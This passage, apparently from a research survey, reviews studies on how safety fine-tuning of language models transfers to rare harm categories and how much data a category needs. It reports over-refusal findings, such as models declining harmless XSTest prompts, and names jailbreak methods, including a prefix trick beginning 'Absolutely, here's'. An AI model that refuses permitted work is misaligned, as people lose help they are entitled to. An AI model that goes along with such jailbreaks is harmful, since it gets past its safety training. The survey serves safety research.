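Even the weakest narrow model, trained on harassment under the subordinate constitution, fell 56 points overall, to 35.8%. On chemical and biological prompts, training on harassment data alone produced two thirds of the reduction that broad training did. On misinformation prompts, training on data about illegal acts produced 86% of the reduction from broad training.

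The remaining failures look much worse. Models trained on harassment answered 39% of chemical and biological prompts harmfully, about four times the rate of the broad models and far too high for such a severe harm. On misinformation, models trained on illegal acts failed about twice as often as the broad ones.

Models trained on illegal acts transferred better overall, perhaps because the label covers many different requests. They did slightly better than the broad models on chemical and biological prompts, but their training data did not exclude that category. One test prompt is a question about where to buy party drugs, which could easily resemble a training prompt about illegal acts.

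The evaluation used only 42 prompts, so a rate near 40% is uncertain by about 14 points in either direction. Del Pinal and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt and treated them as independent in their significance tests, which overstates the precision. The overstatement hardly matters for a fall from 97.6% to 39.3%, but it could affect the ranking of the constitutions. The evaluation also had no harmless prompts that resembled the harmful ones, so the models may have become safer partly by refusing too much. Finally, the starting model had no safety training, and a model that already refuses most harmful requests has less to gain from more examples of other harms.

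The training transferred more than a habit of refusing. The model trained on harassment under the duty-based constitution agreed with 96% of test statements expressing duty-based ethics, up from 63% before safety training. Under the consequentialist constitution, agreement with utilitarian statements rose from 61% to 84%. Del Pinal and colleagues argue that training draws out a character, or "persona", that the model learned to imitate during pretraining. On this second explanation for transfer, the model learns to act like someone who cares about harm in general. This is compatible with a shared harm signal. Orgad and colleagues found that removing the weights behind harmful answers did not prevent emergent misalignment, so the two effects may work through different parts of a model.

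Training on other harms did not transfer to copyright. Even the broad models did badly on HarmBench's copyright prompts, probably because the training prompts contained no good examples of that harm. Del Pinal and colleagues therefore dropped the copyright prompts.

### Images and text

Two years earlier, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, held out a category when fine-tuning models that accept both images and text. Their dataset, VLGuard, has 2,000 training images with about 3,000 instructions and answers written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could read images. It covers privacy, risky behaviour, deception and hateful speech, divided into nine subcategories.

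They mixed this data with 5,000 ordinary examples and trained LLaVA-v1.5-7B on it. The model's compliance rate fell from 87.5% to 0.9% on harmful instructions about harmless images, and from 72.6% to 0.2% on instructions about harmful images.

The researchers trained one model on a random subset of 500 images and another on a subset without any privacy images, the only category they held out. The second model still complied with none of the instructions about harmful privacy images. The test set lists 69 harmful images under personal data. If those were the test cases, the true compliance rate could still be as high as 4%. A score of zero also does not show that the model could answer harmless questions about people in photographs.

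*Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) also held out privacy, but tested a data filter. It trained a reference model on harmful examples from other categories, then used that model to help decide which tokens, or pieces of text, another model should learn from. When the new training data included harmful privacy examples, filtering kept the model much safer than ordinary SFT on the same data. The filter therefore generalised to a harm that the reference model had not been trained on.

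Zong and colleagues also varied the amount of safety data, using 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 samples while holding the ordinary data constant. A small number was enough to improve safety on plain harmful requests. Larger amounts helped against a simple jailbreak, an instruction to begin the answer with "Absolutely, here's". These totals cover all categories, and disinformation has only 55 training images, so a random sample of 100 would contain about three. The good results from small samples suggest that training on some categories improves safety on others, but the researchers did not report scores for each category in this experiment.

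The model originally answered 91.2% of the harmless but alarming-sounding questions from XSTest. After training, it answered 80.8% when the mix included ordinary examples and only 41.6% when it didn't.

Transfer was much weaker from text to images. The researchers trained the same model on an existing safety dataset that contained only text, and compared the shares of harmful requests it complied with:

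| Safety training data | Text request | Harmful text with harmless image | Harmful image | Request written inside an image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | 87.5% | 72.6% | 90.4% |
| Text only | 0.0% | 85.1% | 56.6% | 87.0% |
| VLGuard | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Training on text solved the problem for text requests but barely helped when a harmless image accompanied the harmful text. Training with images also protected the model against text requests. Newer models may combine images and text better, but a category with thousands of text examples and no images could still be rare for requests that include images.

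### When transfer should be weak

These experiments thus tested one limit on transfer, the form of the request. Transfer should also be weak in three other situations, but none of the experiments isolated them, so the case for each is mostly inference.

The first is when the model does not recognise the harm. If a request does not activate the general signal, strengthening the link from that signal to refusal will not help. This could happen with new slang, or with a laboratory question whose danger only a specialist would notice. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) provides some indirect evidence. It used CatQA, the same list of 11 categories as Park and colleagues. Refusal rates were above 80% for seven categories and below that for malware, privacy violations, political campaigning and financial advice. The models did not consistently judge several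 of these four harmful. The failure on copyright may be another example. But none of these studies compared how well a model recognised each harm with how much it gained on that harm from training on others.

A developer can check for this problem by asking the model whether requests from the rare category could cause harm. If it often answers "no", the category probably needs its own examples. A "yes" is less informative, since Qwen could recognise harm without refusing.

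Having too few safety prompts about a category can also lead to failures in it, even if the category seems safe. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) tested a defence meant to keep WildGuard, a guard model, safe during further training on ordinary instructions. The attack success rate for physical harm was 0% in the original model and 0% after further training without the defence, but 10% after training with it. The paper's explanation is that the safety prompts used for the defence included too few about physical harm, so the defence constrained training only weakly in that category.

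Transfer should also be weak, or even harmful, when the right answer is not a refusal. Someone who writes that they are thinking about suicide needs a warm reply, questions about their immediate safety and help finding support. Training on fraud and weapons mostly teaches the model to decline. A curt refusal counts as a success on HarmBench and VLGuard, so those tests cannot reveal this problem.

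The August 2025 version of GPT-5 did poorly on psychosis and mania. This is consistent with weak transfer from other harms, but the deliberately hard test prompts could also explain it. Still, models can distinguish self-harm from other harms, and the models of Del Pinal and colleagues learned the outlook behind their training answers. Demonstrations that respond with care to other harms might therefore help more than flat refusals, but this too is untested.

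In the third situation, the rule depends on local law or a company's policy. Advice on selling home-grown cannabis may be acceptable in one place and forbidden in another. If the prompt doesn't mention a location, the model receives the same input in both cases, and no general signal of harm can separate them. Even if the prompt gives the location, the model needs to know the rule there. Political campaigning and financial advice raise similar problems, since one company may allow what another prohibits.

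Park and colleagues found little or no separate harm signal for those two categories, but they found equally little for fraud and malware, which are wrong almost everywhere. Their result therefore cannot be used to identify which rules depend on policy. Examples of other harms do not contain a rule that depends on policy, so the developer has to supply it through new demonstrations or in writing.

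## Adding a category from a handful of examples or a written rule

If safety training on other harms doesn't fully carry over to a rare category, a developer can first try training on a handful of examples, or writing the rule down and having a model apply it. Both take little effort and work best when the model has already learned most of what it needs to handle the category.

### Repairing a model with one example

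Some companies let customers fine-tune their models, and this can undo the safety training even when the customer's data is harmless. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) weakened five models' refusals by fine-tuning and then restored them. For four of the models, they did this by training on a single demonstration.

They chose the demonstration from 256 harmful requests in 11 categories, each paired with a refusal that Llama-2-7B-Chat had written. The selection method is a two-level optimisation. The inner level trains the damaged model on a candidate selection $w$, which gives a repaired model $\pi_w$. The outer level searches for the selection that minimises

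$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{harmful}}\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_w) + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{task}}\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ft}} \,\|\, \pi_w) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much two models' answers to a prompt differ, $\pi_0$ is the original model, and $\pi_{\text{ft}}$ is the damaged one. The first term is low if the repaired model answers harmful prompts as the original did. The second is low if the repaired model still performs the customer's task as the damaged model does. The third penalises large selections, so it has no effect when every candidate selection has exactly one example.

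For a single example, a developer could skip the optimisation and try all 256 candidates. One repair of Llama-2-7B took about 0.02 GPU-hours, so the whole search would take about five GPU-hours. Selecting ten examples is much harder, because there are more than $10^{17}$ possible sets.

The method selected a question about how to bypass system security checks, paired with a short refusal, and the models trained on it for ten passes. OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires at least ten examples, so GPT-4.1 trained on ten. The table shows harmful response rates on the 330 HEx-PHI prompts.

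| Model | Original | After training on 100 harmful examples | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4.1 (ten examples) | 0.0% | 96.4% | 0.0% |

With 330 prompts, a score of zero still allows a true harmful response rate of up to 0.9%. The results were nearly the same when 1,000 harmful examples were used to damage the models. The repaired models also kept the skills they had learned from the customer's data, such as writing database queries. Adding more safety examples barely lowered the harmful response rate further and began to hurt those skills.

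Zhang and colleagues also tried one example from each category on a damaged Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had a harmful response rate of 95.2%:

| Category of the one example | Harmful response rate after repair |
|---|---|
| General (three examples, tried separately) | 0.0%, 0.0%, 0.3% |
| Illegal activity | 0.6% |
| Privacy violation | 1.2% |
| Fraud and deception | 3.0% |
| Child abuse | 3.3% |
| Physical harm | 3.3% |
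| Political campaigning | 5.8% |
| Adult content | 8.2% |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 12.4% |
| Economic harm | 12.4% |
| Tailored financial advice | 15.2% |
| Malware | 16.4% |

These rates cover the whole test set, so they measure how far one refusal carries over to other harms, and the 16.4% does not mean that malware is hard to learn. Each rate comes from a single example, whose wording may matter more than its category. The question about security checks counts as "general" here, although it is closer to malware than to most other harms.

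### Why one refusal goes so far

Zhang and colleagues explain the result through the gradient, which is the direction in which training on an example moves the weights. For one weight matrix, singular value decomposition splits the gradient $G$ into separate directions:

$$G = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \text{share of the top } k = \frac{\sum_{i \le k} \sigma_i^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

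Each $\sigma_i$ gives the strength of one direction. The matrices in these models have a thousand or more directions, but the top 20 accounted for 86% of the gradient in Llama-2 and 95% in Qwen. A gradient concentrated in so few directions is called "low-rank". The researchers also compared the gradient of the chosen refusal with the average gradient over the whole safety set. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between their main directions was 0.85 to 0.94, depending on the model. Different refusals therefore push the weights in much the same directions, which is why one example can replace many.

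As a further check, they moved the weights of damaged models along only the top 20 directions, and this brought the refusals back. When they moved Llama-2's weights too far, it began to refuse harmless requests.

This fits the idea of a general harm signal that many categories share, but low rank alone is weak evidence for it. Each token in an example contributes at most one direction to the gradient of a weight matrix, so a short example about gardening would also have a low-rank gradient. The overlap between refusals is better evidence, though Zhang and colleagues report it only for the three general examples, and many refusals in the set use similar wording. They also prove, under some assumptions, that the number of training steps depends on the effective rank, not the model's size. The proof concerns how quickly the training loss falls, so it doesn't explain why the model also improves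 on harms that the example never mentions.

### Restoring old behaviour is easier than teaching a new category

These results don't show that one example can teach a model a new category. All five models had already been through safety training, and the harmful fine-tuning seems to have suppressed what they learned without erasing it. Mistral and Qwen returned to slightly below their original rates, so most of their original failures probably remained.

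One of the successful examples contained almost no information about harm. The method picked the request "Tell me something bad" from the Anthropic-HH dataset, with a reply that amounts to "I don't understand". Training on this pair cut Llama-3.1-8B's harmful response rate from 95.5% to zero. The pair can hardly have taught the model why it should refuse to write ransomware, so the model must have learned that earlier.

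The selection method also depends on the original model behaving well, since its first term rewards copying that model's answers to harmful prompts. If safety training had missed a category, the original model might answer prompts in that category harmfully, and the method would favour examples that preserve those harmful answers. Del Pinal and colleagues, who started from a model with no safety training, used hundreds of demonstrations and got a weaker result.

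A developer can still use a handful of examples as a quick test. If ten example refusals fix the model's behaviour in a rare category, the model had probably already learned the relevant behaviour and the examples only elicited it. If they don't, the model probably needs more data or a written rule.

The developer also has to check for over-refusal. Zhang and colleagues tested the repaired models on database queries, maths, summaries, general knowledge and 80 open-ended questions, but not on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A model that refused every question about security could therefore have passed all of these tests.

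### Turning one observed failure into a thousand

A developer who has seen only one harmful request of a new kind can have a model write many variations on it. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) used this approach against jailbreaks in *Rapid Response*. They showed the defender between one and 25 successful uses of each of six jailbreak strategies, then measured how many later attempts still got through.

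For each strategy, Llama-3.1-70B made 1,000 attempts at new variants. It first summarised how the observed prompt worked, then wrote a similar one for a different harmful request. The researchers fine-tuned the guard model Llama Guard 2 on about 5,000 to 6,000 of these attack prompts and an equal number of harmless ones. Training took one pass over the data in batches of 32, or roughly 310 to 375 steps. The guard screened prompts for the chat models GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

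With one observed example per strategy, the guard cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on new prompts that used the same strategies. It cut the rate by 93.6% on modified strategies it had not seen, so about one in 16 of the attacks that had worked before still worked once the attacker changed the method.

Much of this gain came from the variety of the prompts. In a control, the researchers repeated the observed prompts until the dataset was as large as the one with variants. The guard trained on these repeats let through 12% of attacks, averaged over the familiar and modified strategies, compared with about 1.3% for the guard trained on 1,000 variants per strategy. Since the datasets were the same size, extra training steps can't explain the difference. The choice of model to write the variants mattered less. Among models with 8 to 405 billion parameters, switching from the weakest to the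 strongest cut the attack success rate by about 40%, though not every step up in capability helped.

Peng and colleagues compared this guard with four other defences. The closest competitor used text-matching filters written by a language model. After one example, these filters also did well on familiar strategies, but they lost much more of their advantage on the modified ones.

Refusals rose only slightly on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. This was partly because the researchers set the guard's threshold after training so that the system refused harmless training prompts as often as before. Those prompts also came from WildChat, so the guard could have adapted to that kind of text, and the collection's filters had already removed inappropriate content. The test is therefore weak evidence about how the system treats harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

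Some of the variants were also wrong. One was meant to ask for a bomb but instead asked for a household device to warn neighbours of an emergency. Training a guard to block such prompts teaches it to over-refuse. For a rare category, a developer should read at least a sample of the variants before using them.

The disguise was new to this guard, but the requests underneath were about familiar harms such as bombs and hacking. To adapt the method to a new category, a developer would hold the harm constant and vary the wording, the user's situation and the amount of detail. But one example gives little information about where the category ends. A model that writes variants of a single message from someone with delusions would have to guess which other messages call for the same response.

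Peng and colleagues add that the approach suits harms where one failure does limited damage, because the developer has to observe a failure before fixing it. Developers therefore can't rely on it to stop a model from helping with a biological weapon. The approach also assumes that the developer can spot harmful answers afterwards, which is hard if only one in 10,000 messages is harmful.

### Rules that grade the answers

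A written rule can replace many human labels and is easier to change. When OpenAI asked annotators to rank answers to users who mentioned self-harm, some preferred answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries. With a written rule, OpenAI could correct that preference by editing a sentence instead of relabelling the data.

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, turned OpenAI's rules into a reward for reinforcement learning. They split each rule into simple statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". A language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each statement is true. The total reward for answer $c$ to prompt $p$ is

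$$R_{\text{total}}(p,c) = R_{\text{helpful}}(p,c) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

where $R_{\text{helpful}}$ comes from an ordinary reward model trained on helpfulness, the $\phi_i$ are the grader's probabilities and scores derived from them, and the $w_i$ are weights.

To set the weights, the researchers had a model write four answers to each prompt: one ideal, two flawed and one harmful. The rules determine how these should rank, so nobody has to label them. For each pair, the weights are penalised by

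$$\max\left(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(\text{worse}) - R_{\text{total}}(\text{better})\right)$$

which is zero once the better answer leads by at least one point. There are only about 20 weights for each type of response, so a laptop can fit them in minutes, and about 300 prompts per category were enough for a low error rate.

People labelled 518 answers involving erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, and the researchers used these to refine the grader's instructions. For comparison, they trained another model on roughly 27,000 human ratings, covering four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts.

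| Safety training | Harmful answers to unsafe WildChat prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness only) | 30.7% | 1.9% |
| Human ratings | 0.2% | 15.3% |
| Written rules | 4.0% | 3.0% |

Training with the rules removed most of the harmful answers and caused little over-refusal. Training on the human ratings also made the model safer, but far more likely to refuse harmless prompts. An early version trained on the ratings refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation. Its data contained too few low-scored refusals of harmless requests. When the researchers cut the human data to 518 answers, the model did slightly worse than the rule-trained one on both safety and over-refusal.

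Besides the 518 labels, Mu and colleagues needed the 6,700 prompts, which they gathered with a moderation model that could already recognise the harms in question. A developer adding a category that no classifier recognises would have to find prompts some other way. The method also needs a capable grader. The largest grader, comparable in size to GPT-4, judged 93.6% of the statements correctly, while the smallest judged 43.8% correctly. Weaker graders mainly caused over-refusal.

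A correct rule may not be enough, as the self-harm category shows. The rule called for an empathetic reply that acknowledged how the user felt, but the model at first did this badly. Training included about a quarter as many prompts of this type as harmless ones. When the researchers made the numbers roughly equal, the replies' style improved without affecting the other safety measures.

### Rules that the model learns to recall

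Rule-based rewards train a model without giving it the text of the rules. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches a model the rules' text. Developers start with a reasoning model (one that writes out its thinking before it answers) that has had no safety training. They give it a harmful or borderline prompt along with the relevant rules, and it produces reasoning that refers to those rules, followed by an answer. A reward model that is also given the rules filters out poor results.

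The developers then delete the rules from the prompts and use SFT to train the model on the reasoning and answers, so the model has to recall the rules. They then use reinforcement learning, with the same reward model scoring the answers. People write the rules but do not have to label any answers.

OpenAI argues that learning from examples alone is inefficient because the model has to infer the rule behind them. This matters most when examples are scarce. Twenty refusals to give financial advice could reflect a ban on all financial advice, on advice tailored to one person, or on advice about risky investments. A written rule can specify which ban applies in one sentence.

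OpenAI used the method for its o-series models and reported that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o while refusing fewer harmless prompts. That comparison doesn't show how much written rules help with a rare category, because o1, unlike GPT-4o, also reasons before answering. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) later traced unsafe behaviour to the base model, which suggests that learning the rules may not fully replace behaviour the model learned earlier.

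A developer who adds or changes a rule must retrain the model, since the rules are stored in its weights. The method still needs prompts, sorted by category so that each one comes with the right rules.

### Guard models that read a policy

A guard model that reads the rules each time it is used avoids this retraining. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two such models, with 120 and 20 billion parameters. The developer supplies a written policy and a message, and the model reasons about whether the message breaks the policy. To add a category, the developer writes a new policy. OpenAI recommends this approach for new or changing harms, and for developers who have too few examples to train a good classifier.

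OpenAI had been using an internal version of gpt-oss-safeguard called Safety Reasoner. It learned from expert judgments how to apply policies in general, so the same labels help it apply many policies. OpenAI can now change a policy faster than it could retrain a classifier. It often launches a product with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns about the risks. Adjusting a policy serves much the same purpose as rapid response but requires no training. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) added ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard.

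Labelled examples still have an advantage when a developer can get enough of them. OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that training one may be worthwhile for more complex risks. It doesn't say how large the difference is, or how many labels a classifier needs to match gpt-oss-safeguard. A few dozen examples are probably far too few.

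OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tests models on several policies at once and counts a message as correct only if the model gets every policy right. The larger model scored 46.3%, the smaller one 43.6% and Safety Reasoner 52.2%. The ordinary model behind the larger one scored 32.5%, so training on how to apply policies helped. Accuracy on each policy is higher than these scores suggest. If each message came with ten policies and errors were independent, 46.3% would mean about 93% accuracy on each policy. But a developer can't tell from an average across policies how well the model will apply a new one.

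Reading a policy also takes far more computation than running a small classifier. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning has accounted for up to 16% of all computing power. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, a small, fast classifier first picks out the relevant messages, and Safety Reasoner examines only those. This saves computation but partly brings back the shortage of data, because the first classifier has to recognise the subject. If that classifier picks out only 80% of the harmful messages in a rare category, the system can't catch more than 80%, however good the policy is.

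A guard model can also only classify. It can flag a message from someone in a mental health crisis, but another model has to write the reply.

### Guidelines written from a category's name

Writing a good policy takes expertise, so a developer may want a model to do that too. In *SHARD*, Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 write guidelines for a harm category from little more than its name and 11 general principles. The researchers drew these principles from moral philosophy with help from a philosophy professor. One is that a model should withhold information only to prevent demonstrable harm to others.

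The target model uses the guidelines to rewrite a sensitive prompt as a safe request that meets the user's likely need. It then revises its original answer to fit the new request. A judge model keeps the revised answers that it rates as more helpful, and the target model trains on these, paired with the original prompts, so nobody has to write ideal answers. The researchers used about 4,200 prompts and kept a fifth for testing.

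Manoranjan and colleagues aimed to make models more helpful without making them less safe. For Llama-3.1-8B, the judge preferred the answers given after training in 89.7% of cases and the old ones in 9.1%. The method failed on both Mistral models, where the judge preferred the old answers more often. In most safety comparisons, the judge rated the two answers equal. On HarmBench, the trained models' harmful response rates ranged from 0.25% for Qwen3.5-27B to 38.8% for Mistral-7B. The researchers attribute the Mistral models' high rates mainly to weaknesses those models had before the training.

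It is unclear how much the category guidelines contributed. Before any training, the researchers tested the rewriting steps on Qwen3.5-9B with and without the guidelines. The table shows how often the judge preferred the revised answer to the original on two sets of sensitive prompts.

| Guidelines | LinguaSafe | Do-Not-Answer |
|---|---|---|
| General and category | 65.3% | 48.5% |
| General only | 46.2% | 43.5% |
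| None | 62.2% | 57.5% |

Using category guidelines with the general ones worked better than using the general ones alone. But on LinguaSafe, using no guidelines worked almost as well as using both, and on Do-Not-Answer it worked better. Revising the answer mattered much more than the guidelines. When the researchers removed that step, the judge preferred the original answers on both datasets.

Manoranjan and colleagues say that their method extends to a new category once a developer supplies its name. They haven't tested this, because the five broad categories in their tests were all in the training data. A developer would also still need prompts from the new category. The paper's classifier for sorting unlabelled prompts can't find them, because it covers only the original five categories.

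A name also can't convey a local law or a company's policy, such as whether a particular bank wants its chatbot to recommend funds.

### Labelled data and likely failures

| Remedy | Labels for training | Other requirements | Where it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One refusal (Zhang and colleagues) | 1 to 10 demonstrations | Earlier safety training that covered the harm | Categories the model never learned |
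| Guard trained on variants (Peng and colleagues) | 1 observed failure per strategy | A model to write variants, and harmless prompts | Modified strategies, unclear boundaries |
| Rule-based rewards (Mu and colleagues) | 518 answers for four areas | Thousands of prompts and a strong grader | Harms that no classifier can find |
| Deliberative alignment (OpenAI) | No labelled answers | Prompts sorted by category and a reasoning model | Rules that change often |
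| Policy-reading guard (OpenAI) | None for a new policy | Much more computation per message | Complex risks, replies that need care |
| SHARD (Manoranjan and colleagues) | No labelled answers | Prompts sorted by category and a judge model | Local rules, some model families |

The low numbers in the second column don't include test data. In a rare category, testing can easily require more data than the remedy itself.

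None of these experiments tested a model on a harm missing from its earlier safety training, both before and after someone added a rule for it. A developer could do so by removing one category from the safety data, training a model on the rest, and then adding ten examples to one copy of the model, a written rule to another, and both to a third.

Until someone runs the experiment, the choice of method depends on why the model fails. If it recognises the harm but doesn't refuse, a few demonstrations are the easiest thing to try. If the right answer depends on a company's policy, a guard model given the policy can apply it the same day. For psychosis or self-harm, where the reply itself has to be good, training the model with replies graded against written rules is more promising, if the developer can find enough training prompts.

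## How many examples a category needs

If ten examples or a written rule don't fix a rare category, the developer has to collect more data. Since 2023, researchers have published several learning curves for safety training that can help estimate how much. The curves use the total number of safety examples across many kinds of harm, so estimating the number for one category takes some care.

### The first curves

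In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a model with no safety training, on 20,000 ordinary demonstrations plus between 100 and 2,000 safety demonstrations. To make the safety demonstrations, they had GPT-3.5 turn 2,000 questions from a red-teaming dataset into instructions and write safe answers, mostly refusals. Without any safety demonstrations, the model gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers reviewed. Harmfulness began to fall with the first 100 safety demonstrations, and 500 to 1,000 were enough for a large drop. Results were similar for two other models.

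Training took about 625 steps without safety data and about 690 with all of it, so the extra steps can't explain the improvement. But the curve plots an average harmfulness score from another model, not the rate of harmful responses, so it doesn't show how many demonstrations bring that rate below, say, 5%.

With 2,000 safety demonstrations, the model gave overcautious answers to more than half of 50 harmless prompts from XSTest, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?". Its scores on general benchmarks hardly moved, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the problem. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data had too few harmless prompts of this kind. If so, adding more refusals to the training data reduces harmful answers but increases over-refusal, and under a strict limit on over-refusal, refusals alone may not be enough, however many are added.

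The number of examples a category needs also depends on their phrasing. Models trained on safety examples phrased as questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied with harmful instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house") more often than models trained on examples phrased as instructions. A developer with 500 examples in a single format therefore gets weaker protection against requests in other formats.

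Meta ran a larger experiment for *Llama 2* (2023), the report on its second family of open models. Each run started from the pretrained model and used the same roughly 900,000 helpfulness samples, plus 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety samples. The smallest nonzero addition was about 1,000 samples, by which point Bianchi and colleagues had seen most of their improvement. Meta's average safety score kept improving well beyond that, while average helpfulness stayed level.

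The worst answers disappeared gradually as the data grew. In one published example, the model refused to write offensive content only after training on half of the safety data, or about 50,000 samples. Meta's researchers call safety "inherently a long-tail problem" because the difficulty comes from a small number of very specific cases. Rare categories probably make up part of that tail, though Meta did not break these results down by category. Over-refusal also rose with the amount of safety data. It stayed near 0.05% on ordinary prompts but was much higher on 210 borderline ones, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe.

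Meta also noticed that models needed fewer safety examples when their pretraining text was filtered less aggressively. The report gives no figures for this. If the pattern also holds for single categories, a developer who removes a subject from the pretraining text may need more safety examples to teach the model how to handle it.

### From 100 to 2,500 examples

Most developers now start from a model that has already had safety training, often one that later fine-tuning has made less safe. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four safety-trained models on maths problems or medical questions. They mainly study repairing the resulting models by blending some of their layers with those of a safer copy. For comparison, they also tried a simpler remedy, mixing 100 to 2,500 of Bianchi and colleagues' demonstrations into the fine-tuning data. The table shows the percentage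 of harmful responses on DirectHarm, a public set of harmful prompts.

| Model and task | Before fine-tuning | No safety data | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, maths | 5.0 | 27.8 | 10.2 | 10.0 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, medicine | 5.0 | 12.5 | 26.0 | 18.8 | 15.2 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 11.3 | 28.3 | 17.8 | 14.4 | 13.7 | 12.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medicine | 11.3 | 23.5 | 18.9 | 15.1 | 12.5 | 11.8 |
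| Qwen-2-7B, maths | 18.2 | 25.3 | 19.5 | 17.5 | 15.7 | 13.7 |
| Qwen-2-7B, medicine | 18.2 | 26.0 | 15.5 | 14.2 | 13.5 | 12.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, maths | 14.2 | 22.1 | 17.4 | 15.5 | 13.3 | 12.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, medicine | 14.2 | 20.2 | 16.1 | 14.9 | 13.8 | 13.1 |

In seven of the eight rows, the first 100 examples produced between 39% and 87% of the total reduction, and the next 2,400 produced the rest. This is roughly what one would expect if the examples mostly bring back behaviour the model had already learned.

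### A power law and its limits

Learning curves in machine learning often follow a power law, in which each doubling of the data cuts the error by the same proportion:

$$H(n) = A\,n^{-b}$$

The Llama-2 medical runs make a convenient example. The rate fell from 26.0% to 12.2% as the number of safety examples rose 25-fold, so

$$b = \frac{\ln(26.0/12.2)}{\ln 25} = \frac{0.757}{3.219} \approx 0.24$$

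To halve the rate, a developer would need about 19 times as much data ($2^{1/b}$). Cutting the rate from 12.2% to 6.1% would take about 48,000 examples.

A power law can be fitted exactly to any two points, so only the two middle points can test it. It predicts 17.8% at 500 examples and 15.1% at 1,000, and the measured rates were 18.8% and 15.2%. The fit is good, but it is weak evidence for a power law because quite different curves fit equally well.

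Suppose the test prompts fall into three equal groups of harms, each starting at a rate of 34%. The rate falls as $e^{-n/100}$ in the first group and more slowly, as $e^{-n/1000}$, in the second, and it never falls in the third. The overall rates would be 25.8%, 18.3%, 15.5% and 12.3%, all within about half a point of the real ones. After 2,500 examples, the three groups would be at 0%, 3% and 34%, and more data of the same kind would never bring the overall rate below 11%. A close fit is easy to get with several adjustable numbers and only four points. But if a developer's rare category were in the third group, the smooth overall curve would not show that its rate wasn't falling.

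Sampling error makes the exponent even less certain. If each rate was measured on 400 independent prompts, the exponent could plausibly be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.33, so halving the rate could take between 8 and 150 times as much data.

A more serious problem with this row of the table is that the same model had a harmful response rate of 12.5% after medical fine-tuning with no safety data. If the two results are comparable, adding 100 safety examples doubled the rate, and adding 2,500 brought it back to where it started. A mismatch between the two sets of runs seems more likely than a real effect, but either way, this row has the steepest curve in the table and is the least reliable. The same calculation for the other seven rows gives exponents of only 0.06 to 0.15, so halving the rate would take between about 110 and 50,000 times the data. In practice, adding more of the same examples wouldn't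 halve the rate.

The number of safety examples seems to have mattered more than their share of the data. The 2,500 safety examples made up at most 1.2% of the medical data but 28% of the maths data, yet the three newer models ended within about a point of each other on the two tasks. However, the maths runs also made six passes over the data, while the medical runs made only two.

### Models whose safety training is intact

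Djuhera and colleagues also trained the four original models, before any other fine-tuning, on safety demonstrations alone. Here a few hundred examples did most of the work, and more sometimes made things worse:

| Model | Original | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.0% | 3.0% | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.3% | 8.9% | 7.1% | 6.3% | 6.4% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 18.2% | 15.5% | 6.8% | 7.5% | 9.2% |
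| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14.2% | 11.1% | 5.8% | 6.3% | 8.7% |

The increase for the two Qwen models is hard to interpret. Every run made ten passes over its training data, so 500 examples meant about 160 training steps and 2,500 meant about 780. The longer training could have caused the increase, or it could be due to chance. These scores also don't measure over-refusal.

*Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar plateau in a newer kind of model. A mixture-of-experts model sends each piece of text through only a few of its many subnetworks, and the paper's method retrains the ones that jailbreaks activate most. In most settings, 25% to 50% of the available jailbreak prompts worked about as well as all of them. The paper reports fractions instead of counts, so we can't tell from this result how many examples a category needs. The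 prompts were also disguised versions of requests that the model already refused in plain form, so it isn't surprising that half as many examples of the same disguise were enough. The result could be quite different for a harm that the model has never learned to refuse.

### From 100 to 63,094 preference pairs

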